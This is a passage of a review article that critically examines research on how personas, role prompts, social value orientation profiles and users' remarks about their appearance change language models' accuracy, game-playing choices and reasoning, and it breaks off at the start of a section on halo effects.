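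Their proposed solution, PRISM, uses persona behaviour selectively. The model answers practice questions with and without personas and judges which answers are better. A small add-on then learns from the better persona answers, and a gate activates it only for some new questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate activated the add-on for only about 6% of MMLU questions. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, while the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

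### Does a persona divert the model from recall?

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona activates an instruction-following mode at the expense of factual recall. They point out that accuracy fell more with longer personas and in models trained more heavily to obey system prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, which they rank highest for such training, lost 22.1 points, while Mistral-7B, which has no default system prompt, lost 1.4.

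Neither pattern is clear-cut. The five-token label lowered scores by 3.6 points, about two thirds of the 5.3 points lost with the 150-token description. The reasoning models don't fit the ranking either, since R1-Llama-8B lost only 2.6 points while R1-Qwen-7B lost 18.2. Some of Llama-3.1-8B's loss may be unrelated to personas, because its score fell by 4.4 points when the researchers replaced its default system prompt with an empty one.

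The scoring method raises a bigger doubt. Instead of having the models write out answers, the researchers counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D was most probable as the next token. They did this to measure knowledge separately from the ability to follow a format, but a change in the prompt can also make a model favour one letter regardless of the question. Something like this probably happened to Llama-3.1-8B. With the "helpful assistant" persona, it scored 68.0% on the miscellaneous subjects, but its score in social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had lost access to its knowledge would guess and score about 25%, and there is no obvious reason why this persona would affect social sciences such as economics but not miscellaneous subjects such as nutrition.

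*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models followed other instructions less well when given a role, which is evidence against the idea that a persona puts them into an instruction-following mode. The researchers took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, made a copy of each without the role, and added the same rules to both versions. A program could check these rules, which included an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. With the role, the share of responses that obeyed every rule was 17 to 30 percentage points lower in all eight models. It fell from 78.4% to 58.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 74.9% to 58.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

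Hu and colleagues could reasonably reply that the role is itself an instruction and competes with the others, but that would be competition between instructions, not between instructions and memory. The size of the drop also calls for some caution. Without a role, the eight models obeyed all the rules in 75% to 89% of cases. With one, every model, from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to Gemini 3 Flash, obeyed them all in only 52% to 60%. Such a uniform result could partly reflect how the researchers wrote the paired prompts.

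In the experiment with school roles, Sarapat and colleagues let their models reason and write out an answer. A simple role lowered the three models' scores by less than one percentage point on average. If a persona blocked recall, scores should have fallen noticeably there too. The models were newer than those of Hu and colleagues, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, but it suggests that any loss of recall is avoidable.

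Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, looked for the components inside a model through which a persona affects its answers. They changed one word of the persona, for example from "good student" to "bad student", and selected MMLU questions that the model got right with one word and wrong with the other. Then they copied the internal activity of single components from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the correct answer recovered. In Llama 3.2 1B, early layers and attention layers in the middle of the network mattered most. The early layers turned the persona word into a richer representation of its meaning, which the attention layers then used to influence the answer.

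This evidence suggests that the persona's meaning affects the answer directly, without a general switch from recall to obedience. But the probability of the correct answer was only 0.0027 lower with negative personas than with positive ones, about a quarter of a percentage point. An effect this small can't explain a loss of 22 points, which may have a quite different cause. Repeating the MMLU test with meaningless text in place of the personas, and again with written answers, would show how much of the loss is due to the roles.

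### More depth, less clarity

People who ask for advice or an explanation care about more than correctness. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with no role, a generic expert role, or a detailed role selected from a set of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers on six qualities from 1 to 5. The best method of selecting a detailed role raised expertise depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving the overall average at 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with one.

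Accuracy hardly changed, at 4.05 both with no role and with the generic one, and about 4.0 with the detailed roles. The judge model graded answers without an answer key, so its grades are weaker evidence about accuracy than MMLU scores. GPT-4o mini did slightly better with detailed roles on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, but did better with no role on requests for explanations, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation.

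Ji and colleagues found a similar gain in depth for most of their models. In one example, the user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. The model gave a generic outline when the prompt included no role. When the prompt added "as a data scientist", the answer included a way to deal with the small number of septic patients in the data and a warning that the usual aggressive use of fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. Expert depth rose by nearly 20 percentage points of the scale for Qwen3.5-4B and by 7.7 for GPT-5.4, but did not change for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

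It is uncertain whether roles also made the answers more correct. The main judge, a Qwen model, gave GPT-5.4 higher marks for correctness with a role and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lower ones. When other companies' models regraded a sample, the overall effect on correctness was positive or negative depending on the judge. The gain in depth remained when the judges changed and when the researchers adjusted for longer answers.

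### Why the studies disagree

Three experiments with Llama 3.1 8B had different results. Expert roles mostly did not hurt its performance in tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, but it lost 22 points in tests by Hu and colleagues. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), ten personas raised its accuracy by an average of 10.4 points, with a professor persona adding the most (12.8). All ten helped, which suggests that the personas led the model to answer more carefully, not that a particular role gave it cultural knowledge.

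The type of task explains some of the disagreement. A role can indicate what kind of answer is wanted, which helps when a patient asks for advice but makes little difference when the only possible replies are A, B, C and D. It cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Scoring matters for the same reason. Luz de Araujo and colleagues extracted answers from the text the models wrote, whereas Hu and colleagues used the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters.

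Persona length and placement also differ between studies. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-sentence personas, and Hu and colleagues used descriptions of up to 150 tokens. Longer descriptions lowered accuracy on MMLU but strengthened the safety persona, so the best length depends on the aim. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Llama gained more and lost less with the persona in the system prompt than in the user message. Placement made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral.

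The model may matter most. On the questions about Igbo culture, personas changed the accuracy of frontier models by at most 0.8 points. They lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the model that gained 10.4 points. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to results from another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, using 57 personal attributes and seven families of open models, though rather than accuracy they measured which of two options a model chose. Patterns in how training had changed each attribute's influence in one family added almost nothing to predictions about another. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful, while replacing only its worked examples often did little harm.

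## Role descriptions in games with payoffs

Any persona should aim for the right answer on an exam question, but in a game with payoffs, a persona can conflict with an incentive. The model's choice then shows which has more influence. The avatar images in the ultimatum game were a poor test of this because fierce characters kept more money, which the payoffs rewarded anyway. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested the conflict directly by giving models roles in environmental policy, including some that fit poorly with the highest-payoff action.

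### Four roles and a payoff table

Four agents, all running on the same model, play an Industrialist, a Government, an Environmental Activist and a Citizen. Each makes one choice without seeing the others'. The Industrialist can pollute or produce cleanly, the Government can regulate or not, the Activist can campaign or not, and the Citizen can buy green or cheap products. Each scenario sets a payoff for every player under each of the 16 possible combinations of choices.

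A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In symbols, a* is an equilibrium if

uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ*)

for every player i and every alternative aᵢ, where uᵢ is the player's payoff and a₋ᵢ* stands for what the others do.

In a scenario about a debt crisis, the Industrialist receives 15.0 for polluting and −0.5 for producing cleanly if nobody regulates, campaigns or buys green. If the other three all act for the environment, the payoffs are 9.5 and 3.0. Polluting gives the Industrialist between 6.5 and 15.5 more whatever the others do, so an Industrialist who cares only about payoffs will always pollute. This means all four acting for the environment, which the paper calls the Green Transition, can't be an equilibrium. The equilibrium is the Tragedy of the Commons, in which all four take the harmful or passive option.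 Twelve of the 53 scenarios had this structure. In the other 41, the Green Transition was an equilibrium and the Tragedy was not.

The experiment varied whether agents in a strategic game had a persona or were simply numbered players, and whether they saw the full payoff table or had to infer the incentives from a story. The personas described motives as well as jobs. The Industrialist, for example, preferred profitability but worried that scandals could bring harsh regulation. Four older open models each played every scenario five times in each condition.

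### How often play reached an equilibrium

The table gives the share of games that ended in a Nash equilibrium.

| Scenarios | Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy | Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Tragedy | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Tragedy | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
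| Tragedy | Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Green | Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Green | Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Green | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Green | Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

When the payoff table was visible, adding personas cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B reached the equilibrium in the Tragedy scenarios from 90% to zero. Llama and Mistral never reached it in those scenarios, with or without a persona, so only the Qwen results can show a role overriding an incentive.

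The prompt that replaced the persona also told agents to choose "based on the payoff information provided", which the persona prompt did not. Even for Qwen, some of the 90 points may therefore come from this instruction rather than from removing the persona.

The Green scenarios also cast doubt on how well Qwen2.5-32B used the payoffs. A model that could work out equilibria from the payoff table should have found them in both kinds of scenario, but without personas Qwen2.5-32B found them in only 16.6% of Green games. Perhaps it favoured the selfish-looking option in both, which was the equilibrium in the other scenarios but not in the Green ones.

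Reaching an equilibrium also requires all four agents to make their equilibrium choices. If each did so 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would do so in only 0.8⁴ = 41% of games. A rate of zero is therefore possible even if some roles responded to their payoffs. In one game with personas and visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-7B's Industrialist polluted and cited the payoffs of 15.0 and 14.0 as its reason. But the Tragedy equilibrium also requires the Activist not to campaign, which is much more out of character. The paper's breakdown shows that no Tragedy scenario with personas and visible payoffs ended in a full Green Transition either, so the four agents must have made a mixture of choices.

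In the paper, over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were Green Transitions. Agents with personas almost never reached an equilibrium in the Tragedy scenarios, so nearly all their equilibria came from the Green ones. The figure does not mean that personas led agents to a green outcome when polluting had the higher payoff.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad did not vary the size of the incentive within a scenario, so their results can't show how much extra profit would outweigh a role. The Tragedy results also come from only 12 scenarios.

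### Rewording the roles

The experiment included seven versions of the personas. One replaced "Industrialist" with "Business Leader" and made similar substitutions for the other roles. Another gave only the name of the role, and a third turned the Industrialist into a profit-maximizing executive who saw regulation as a threat. Across the versions, a scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes, depending on the model, and sometimes as many as five.

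Rewording therefore seems to have mattered, but the result is hard to interpret because the paper does not compare these numbers with the variety that repeated runs of a single wording would produce. It also does not report equilibrium rates for each version. Rates for the version that told agents to maximize their payoff and use the persona only for style would have helped separate the effect of the role from the effect of the instruction.

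Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, isolated the effect of a persona's layout. Their agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times per condition, always with a persona that was strategic and wanted to maximize its payoff. When both players were GPT-5.2, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the persona in a bulleted list than in a paragraph of prose. Changing the format changed cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

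### One-line dispositions

A role such as "Industrialist" doesn't specify what the character wants, so the model's choices may depend more on a stereotype than on the prompt. In an economic crisis scenario with hidden payoffs, Qwen2.5-7B chose clean production as the Industrialist, even though its reasoning included the point that polluting was more profitable in the short term. It cited sustainability and corporate responsibility, neither of which appeared in its persona. Stating the character's disposition in the prompt should reduce the reliance on stereotypes.

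A one-word role description does not reliably produce the behavior it names, however. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told agents either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" and had five commercial models play 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They also multiplied all the payoffs by constants from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. At the eight larger scales, "cooperative" agents cooperated more often than "selfish" ones by about 21 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The label made no reliable difference for GPT-5.4 Nano, and "cooperative" agents cooperated less often than "selfish" ones by 30 points for Grok 4.20 and 68 for Qwen3 235B. At the two smallest scales, "cooperative" agents cooperated less often for all five models.

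Han and colleagues could not establish why. The label may have been ambiguous, because the prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation, where a cooperative suspect might be one who helps the police instead of an accomplice. But this ambiguity would not explain why the effect changed with the size of the payoffs.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) is a more precise description of a disposition. It measures how much a person weighs other people's gains relative to their own. In the standard test, the person makes six choices between ways of dividing points with a stranger. If the person keeps x̄ points on average and gives ȳ,

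SVO = arctan((ȳ − 50) / (x̄ − 50)).

Someone who keeps 80 and gives 70 scores arctan(20/30), or about 34°. Scores above 57.15° count as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as cooperative, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and lower ones as competitive. The tangent of the angle is roughly the weight a person puts on the other person's points, so someone at 34° values a point for a stranger about two thirds as much as a point for themselves.

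In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave such profiles to eight models and had them play a Centipede Game. Two players alternate for up to six turns, choosing each time to take or pass. A shared pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. When a player takes, the game ends, and that player gets 75% of the pot while the other gets 25%. If the first player takes at once, the split is 30 to 10. If both pass until the last turn, the second player can take 180 and leave 60. Passing on the last turn gives each player nothing in the "zero-end" version and 140 in the "fair-end" version.

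Players who care only about their own points should take immediately in both versions. On the last turn, 180 is better than 140 or nothing, so the second player will take. The first player can foresee this and should take 150 on the fifth turn instead of ending up with 60. The same reasoning applies on every earlier turn.

A concern for the other player changes the calculation. With a weight of w on the other's points, passing on the last turn of the fair-end version is better if

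140 + 140w > 180 + 60w,

which means w > 0.5, or an SVO above about 27°. So a profile of this kind does not compete with the payoffs as a role might. It specifies how much each player's payoff should count.

### How closely the models matched people

The comparison data came from *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), in which 164 people played the zero-end version and 162 played the fair-end version. The participants had also taken the SVO test, which yielded 56 distinct profiles. For each profile, the model's prompt listed the six choices, the resulting score and its category, and included an instruction to act accordingly. The researchers then averaged the model's answers, weighting each profile by how common it was among the participants.

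They measured fit by the mean absolute error over the six turns,

MAE = (1/6) Σ |pₙ(model) − pₙ(people)|,

where pₙ is the probability of taking on turn n if the game gets that far. An error of 0.1 means that the model was off by ten percentage points on an average turn.

Without profiles, the models' average error was 0.32 in the zero-end version and 0.46 in the fair-end version. With profiles, it fell to 0.24 and 0.28. The average reduction per model was 25% in the zero-end version and 36% in the fair-end version. The lowest errors, about 0.1, came from Qwen3.5-27B in the zero-end version when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice, and from GPT-5.4-Mini in the fair-end version when the prompt asked it to choose as a participant.

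In the zero-end version, the other six models, even with the profiles, matched people less closely than a player who tossed a coin on every turn would have. In the fair-end version, coin tosses would still have matched people better than three of the eight models did. On most turns of that version, people took about 20% of the time, so a player who ignored the profiles and had a fixed 20% chance of taking would probably also have had a low error. GPT-5.4-Mini had less than a 23% chance of answering all the comprehension questions about the game correctly, so its good fit is weak evidence that it understood the rules.

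Better evidence that the profiles mattered comes from how the models' choices varied with SVO. Higher scores made taking less likely on every turn except the last one of the zero-end version, where passing would leave both players with nothing. On the third turn of the fair-end version, the curve fitted to all eight models gives

P(take) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.243 − 0.0506 × SVO)),

which is 70% at 8° and 35% at 37°, two of the most common scores among the participants.

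The models' choices may have depended more on SVO than people's choices did. If both players follow the fitted curves, raising their SVO from 8° to 37° delays the average end of the game from turn 2.3 to 3.5 in the fair-end version and from 2.2 to 2.8 in the zero-end version. Among people, the average was 2.9 for pairs with no prosocial player and 3.4 for pairs with two. The comparison is rough because each human group contained a range of scores.

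The prompt stated the score and category as well as the six choices, so it is unclear whether a model could have inferred the disposition from the choices alone. The results also provide little evidence about the models' own preferences. When the models took the SVO test without a profile, the order of the options affected their scores, and GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when giving its own answers but as prosocial when asked to predict someone else's. On average, these scores did not predict how the models played without a profile.

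### Consistency across models

In the role experiment, making the payoffs visible and removing the personas led the two Qwen models to the Tragedy equilibrium, disrupted Mistral's coordination in the Green scenarios without producing that equilibrium, and barely affected Llama. SVO profiles had a more uniform effect. They generally brought play closer to that of people, though many models kept much of their usual style. This is consistent with an earlier simulation in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), where agents with low SVO scores rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered.

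The role experiment used older and mostly smaller models, so the type of persona may not be the only reason for the difference. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested stated preferences on three newer models. They wrote 24 profiles describing how much weight an agent should give to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment, then estimated those weights from the agent's choices in three games. The correlation between the instructed and estimated weights ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across the games and from 0.85 to 0.92 across the models.

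The match was less exact for some individual preferences. For agents told to care only about the environment, the weight should have been 1. The average estimate was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss and 0.88 in one about contributing to a public good, but only 0.42 in one about using a shared resource. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each profile, so they could not tell whether stated preferences are less sensitive to rewording than roles.

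## Users who mention their own appearance

Developers put personas and stated preferences in a prompt because they want the model to act on them. A user who once mentioned being tall and later asks about a quarrel at work hasn't asked the model to consider their height, but an assistant with a memory feature may still store the remark and add it to the later prompt. Fang and colleagues built DRIFTLENS to measure how such remarks, including ones about looks, affect a model's reasoning.

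### The questions and the remarks

The method requires questions whose answers should not depend on the user's looks. Fang and colleagues took candidates from seven public collections covering careers, ethics, finance, law, health and everyday dilemmas. A model discarded questions that asked for facts, had a checkable answer or depended on who was asking. Human annotators reviewed the rest, and 422 questions remained. In one example, the user wonders whether it was wrong to ask a new neighbour if her African children were adopted.

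The remarks covered ten kinds of personal attribute. Seventeen remarks were about appearance, including "I am tall", "I am unattractive" and "I have poor hygiene". The researchers classed nine others, such as "I have a distinctive nose", as physical traits, and "I use a wheelchair" as a disability. They simulated memory by putting one remark before each question, and asked the models only for numbered reasoning steps followed by an answer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and the small Qwen3-4B.

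### From a remark to a drift score

A larger Qwen model labelled each reasoning step with one of 11 values, such as "security and stability" or "emotional depth and authentic connection". This turned every response into a short sequence of labels. Drift is the distance between a model's label sequences with and without the remark.

Fang and colleagues measured that distance in two ways. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines up the two sequences in order, allows one step to match several, and counts the mismatches in the best alignment:

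DTW = min Σ c(vᵢ, uⱼ) / max(n, m).

Here c is 0 if two labels are the same and 1 if they differ, and n and m are the numbers of steps. The second measure, SRI, is an average of two parts:

SRI = ½ × edits / max(n, m) + ½ × JS.

"Edits" is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, compares how often each label occurs, ignoring order. Both range from 0 (no drift) to 1.

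In one example, the user asks for a gentle way to suggest that a man with thinning hair should shave his head. When the user didn't mention their own appearance, the model wrote three steps, all labelled "cultural respect and tradition". When the user added "I have a distinctive nose", the third step's label became "social equity and justice". One mismatch in three steps gives a DTW of 0.33. The JS distance is 0.44, so SRI is ½ × 0.33 + ½ × 0.44, or about 0.39. The answer also changed, from recommending a private, considerate talk about the benefits of shaving to suggesting praise for the way the man's style "highlights your unique features". This phrase seems to apply the user's remark about their own nose to the man.

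When the prompt with the question about the neighbour included "I describe myself as conventionally attractive", all three labels changed from "cultural respect and tradition" to "emotional depth and authentic connection", so DTW and SRI are both 1, the maximum. The model's verdict also changed, from yes, the question may have been inappropriate, to no, the user was "not necessarily wrong".

The written reasoning changed much less than that score implies. Both versions describe the question as sensitive and possibly intrusive, and neither mentions the user's looks. Fang and colleagues later retrained the model to resist irrelevant details. The retrained model speculated that being attractive might be related to why the user asked, but its labels matched the original ones, so its drift was zero. The drift score therefore doesn't show whether the model used the remark.

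Labelling errors also add drift. When the Qwen labeller processed the same responses twice, it chose the same label 91.35% of the time. If its errors are independent, a three-step sequence would get the same labels both times in about 76% of cases (0.9135³). Drift scores are meaningful only when compared with the drift that occurs when nothing has been added.

### How much appearance changed the reasoning

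On Claude Sonnet 4.6, personal remarks raised DTW roughly 30 to 50% above its normal run-to-run level, much more than meaningless filler did but less than major life events did. All ten kinds of remark had a significant effect on all four models. The table gives the range of Cohen's d for SRI across the ten kinds, measured against runs with nothing added.

| Model | Smallest d | Largest d |
|---|---|---|
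| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Appearance and physical traits ranked in the top half on Sonnet and Qwen3-4B for how much they shifted the model's reasoning. Being transgender or cisgender and having a disability usually ranked highest, while education and age tended to rank lower. The ranking matters little, though, because the top and bottom of the list are so close. On Sonnet they differ by only 0.13, so a remark about looks shifted the reasoning about as much as one about a job or a degree.

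The change also looks smaller in raw units. In the retraining tests, Qwen3-4B had an average DTW of 0.242 before retraining. Even life events raised its drift by only 23.2%. If remarks about looks did no more than that, they added at most

0.242 − 0.242 / 1.232 ≈ 0.05,

or about one relabelled step in twenty. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different tests.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the remark being personal. The filler consisted of blank spaces, punctuation and words such as "Okay". A stricter control would be a meaningful sentence about something else, such as a library's opening hours. An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that the choice of control could matter. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models a 42-question test of emotional understanding. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 69% with nothing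 added, 58 or 59% depending on which user profile was added, and 44% with an unrelated conversation before the question. The conversations may have been longer than the profiles, but they lowered the score without describing the user.

DRIFTLENS also pools all 17 appearance remarks, so it can't show whether models treat users who say they are attractive differently from users who say they are unattractive, as a halo effect would predict.

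### Whether the answers changed

Fang and colleagues inspected responses in DRIFTLENS by hand and found that the answers often remained plausible, although human raters found them less helpful and more distracted. The reversed verdict about the neighbour shows that the final advice can change, but Fang and colleagues did not count how often it did.

*The Personalization Trap* provides better evidence about answers because its questions have correct ones. In one, a man named Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels, which has nothing to do with the user's life. The researchers wrote 30 pairs of profiles, each with a privileged and a disadvantaged version, and removed nine questions that annotators thought might depend on the profile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of the questions correctly with no profile, 80.1% with privileged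 profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. Llama 3.2 90B's accuracy fell from 84.9% with no profile to 64.9% and 62.2%, respectively. For both models, adding a profile lowered accuracy far more than changing it from privileged to disadvantaged.

Most of the 15 models did worse with profiles, but some of the reported differences are trivial. For example, the paper marks Phi-4-mini's fall from 54.55% to 54.08% as significant, although the difference is equivalent to about a sixth of one question.

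A supplementary test in the same paper found no significant effect of disability, wealth or education. The researchers added these facts to ten profiles and tested three models. Users who stated a disability got about as many correct answers as users who stated that they had none. DRIFTLENS found disability to be among the strongest cues, but a difference in method may explain this. It compared prompts with and without a remark and examined the reasoning, while the supplementary test compared two remarks and scored the answers. Any remark, whatever its content, could disturb the reasoning without changing the answer. With only ten profiles, the supplementary test could also have missed a modest effect.

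*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also reports a null result for how often models agree with users when they shouldn't. Pairing one person's questions with another person's profile changed that rate by an average of 0.35 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.77). The rate rose for some models and fell for others. An irrelevant fact such as "I am tall" resembles a mismatched profile more than a matching one, so its average effect on the rate is probably small too.

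### When a model should use the detail

DRIFTLENS covers only cases where the remark should make no difference. Annotators screened out pairings such as the distinctive nose with a question about who should be allowed to buy beauty products, so the results don't show whether models adapt well when looks or bodies are relevant.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts stored facts by whether a model should ignore them, may use them or must use them. For example, a model should ignore a user's taste for Sichuan food when answering a question about the weather and may use it when ordering dinner, but it must take into account that a user is vegetarian when ordering. By the same reasoning, a model should ignore a user's height when advising on a dispute with a colleague and use it when recommending a bicycle frame.

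In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled users, who described both good and bad uses of such facts. One was pleased when ChatGPT remembered their wheelchair and suggested accessible outings, and another when an assistant considered their body weight when discussing medication doses. But a third, while planning a trip, kept seeing the same wheelchair-taxi company mentioned in answers where it was irrelevant. Another had once mentioned that caregivers prepared things in the morning. From then on, whenever the assistant recommended a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap.

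Models also fail to use relevant personal details. Five of the 12 participants said an assistant had ignored a physical limitation they had told it about. One participant, who cannot stand, had told the assistant their condition, but it still warned them not to stand up too quickly. The sample is too small to show how common either failure is, but ignoring every personal detail would make the second worse.

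Retrieving only the facts related to a question may limit the loss of quality from irrelevant personalization, but it may not narrow gaps between users. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a fixed user profile caused nearly all of that loss, while retrieved memories had no significant effect of their own. In *The Personalization Trap*, the gap between privileged and disadvantaged users was about the same whether the model received the whole profile or only its three most relevant sentences.

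### Questions of fact

A user's looks should not affect the answer to a mathematics problem, but DRIFTLENS did not test this. It used mathematics and general-knowledge questions only to check that retraining hadn't damaged the models. The nearest evidence concerns other attributes of the user. (Names and favourite colours can lower test scores when they belong to the model's own persona, but that is a different cue.)

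In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) had models mark a user's exam answer as right or wrong after the user had stated their sex. Where the difference was significant, the models accepted the answer more often from a woman than from a man, even when it was incorrect. The facts were the same in both cases, so the change was unwarranted.

In experiments by Weeber and colleagues, models judged the truth of medical claims less accurately when the user message contained a name or stated an age, gender or ethnicity. Differences between groups were significant in 6 of 18 combinations of cue and attribute for these claims, compared with 10 of 18 when users asked whether to seek medical care.

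Longer profiles and histories can also make factual answers worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, adding a user's profile raised inappropriate agreement on factual questions from 16.6% to 21.7%. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that three models answered factual questions less accurately as the prompt included more of the user's history. Neither result isolates the effect of appearance, and the second may be partly due to prompt length.

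### Rewording the remark

The DRIFTLENS remarks include several wordings of the same fact, such as "I am short" and a longer sentence about having been shorter than average since childhood. The average for appearance therefore doesn't depend on one phrase. But the paper doesn't report results for each wording separately, so readers can't tell whether rewording a particular remark changes its effect.

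Studies of race, gender and age suggest that rewording a cue slightly matters less than changing its type. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured how much each cue shifted the answers to individual questions. Replacing one list of names with another produced almost identical shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and explicit labels such as "User is a Black male", and about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues.

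Conclusions about bias were less stable. In eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave significant racial differences in opposite directions. The same was true of gender, including in salary advice from all three models. This calls for caution about results such as those in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), where four models advised men to ask for an average of $5,820 more than women. The gap ranged from $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model, and a different cue might also have changed it.

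Where the cue appears may matter for DRIFTLENS in particular. Weeber and colleagues compared groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in 20 when the user message stated the attribute, in 9 when the model saw a real past conversation, and in 1 when the system prompt gave only a name. They suspect that models treat an explicit statement from the user as a request to take it into account. Fang and colleagues put "I am tall" directly before the question, where it reads like something the user has just chosen to mention. An assistant that learned the user's height from an old conversation might react less.

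## People judged by their looks

When a recruiter uploads an applicant's photograph, the cue is about a person the model has to assess, rather than about the model or its user. Research has found that people tend to credit good-looking strangers with unrelated good qualities, which is known as the halo effect, and models might do the same.

### The halo effect in people

The classic study is *What Is Beautiful Is Good*, which Dion, Berscheid and Walster published in 1972. As lecture notes in the University of Southampton's *Physical Attractiveness* describe it, participants rated pictures of men and women who had been classed as good-looking, average or homely in a pretest. They rated the good-looking people as more confident, kind, warm, outgoing and modest, and expected them to have more success in most areas of life. The stereotype held whether men judged women or women judged men.

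Looking back on the study, Dion (1990) suggested in *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness* that most people, if asked, would have denied judging character by a face and said that you can't judge a book by its cover. But the ratings showed that looks did influence them.

The effect is smaller and more selective than the 1972 title implies. In a 1991 meta-analysis, Eagly and colleagues found a moderate average effect that varied considerably between studies. It was largest for social competence, intermediate for intellectual competence, and near zero for integrity and concern for others. In *Don’t Judge a Book by Its Cover, Revisited*, 118 judges watched videos of 118 women reading a weather forecast. The judges attributed more desirable traits to the attractive women, but the women's attractiveness had no relation to the values the judges thought they held.

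### The same face with and without a beauty filter

To look for a halo effect in models, Gulati and colleagues needed pictures that differed in attractiveness and as little else as possible. They chose existing photographs of 462 people from two research collections, all wearing identical clothing and a neutral expression in front of a uniform background. They paired each photograph with a copy altered by a beauty filter from a popular selfie app, which gave 924 images. At least 25 people had rated each image. With the filter, 96.1% of the faces scored as more attractive and none scored as less attractive.

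However, the filter may have changed more than attractiveness. In earlier work by the same group, people thought the filtered faces looked younger, so some of the effect could be due to apparent age. The retouching itself could also matter, since a model that has to label the person in a picture "professional" or "amateur" might favor "professional" when the image is polished, whatever the face looks like. A second filter that altered the photographs without making anyone more attractive would have helped separate these explanations.

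The seven open models had 4 to 13 billion parameters. They answered 91 two-choice questions about jobs, traits and living conditions, 33 of which offered a positive and a negative trait. Each model answered each question 12 times per image, and the image's score was the share of answers that named the positive trait. If a model called someone confident in nine answers and insecure in three, the score was 0.75.

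Gulati and colleagues compared the scores with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which puts all 924 scores in order and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. With N images in total, the test statistic is

H = (N − 1) × R²,

where R² is the share of the variance in the ranks that the filter explains. A value above 6.63 is significant at the paper's threshold of p < 0.01. With 924 images, the filter has to explain only 0.7% of the variance to reach it. The test also treats the two sets of images as unrelated, although they show the same people. A test on matched pairs would probably have been even more sensitive.

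### Which traits changed

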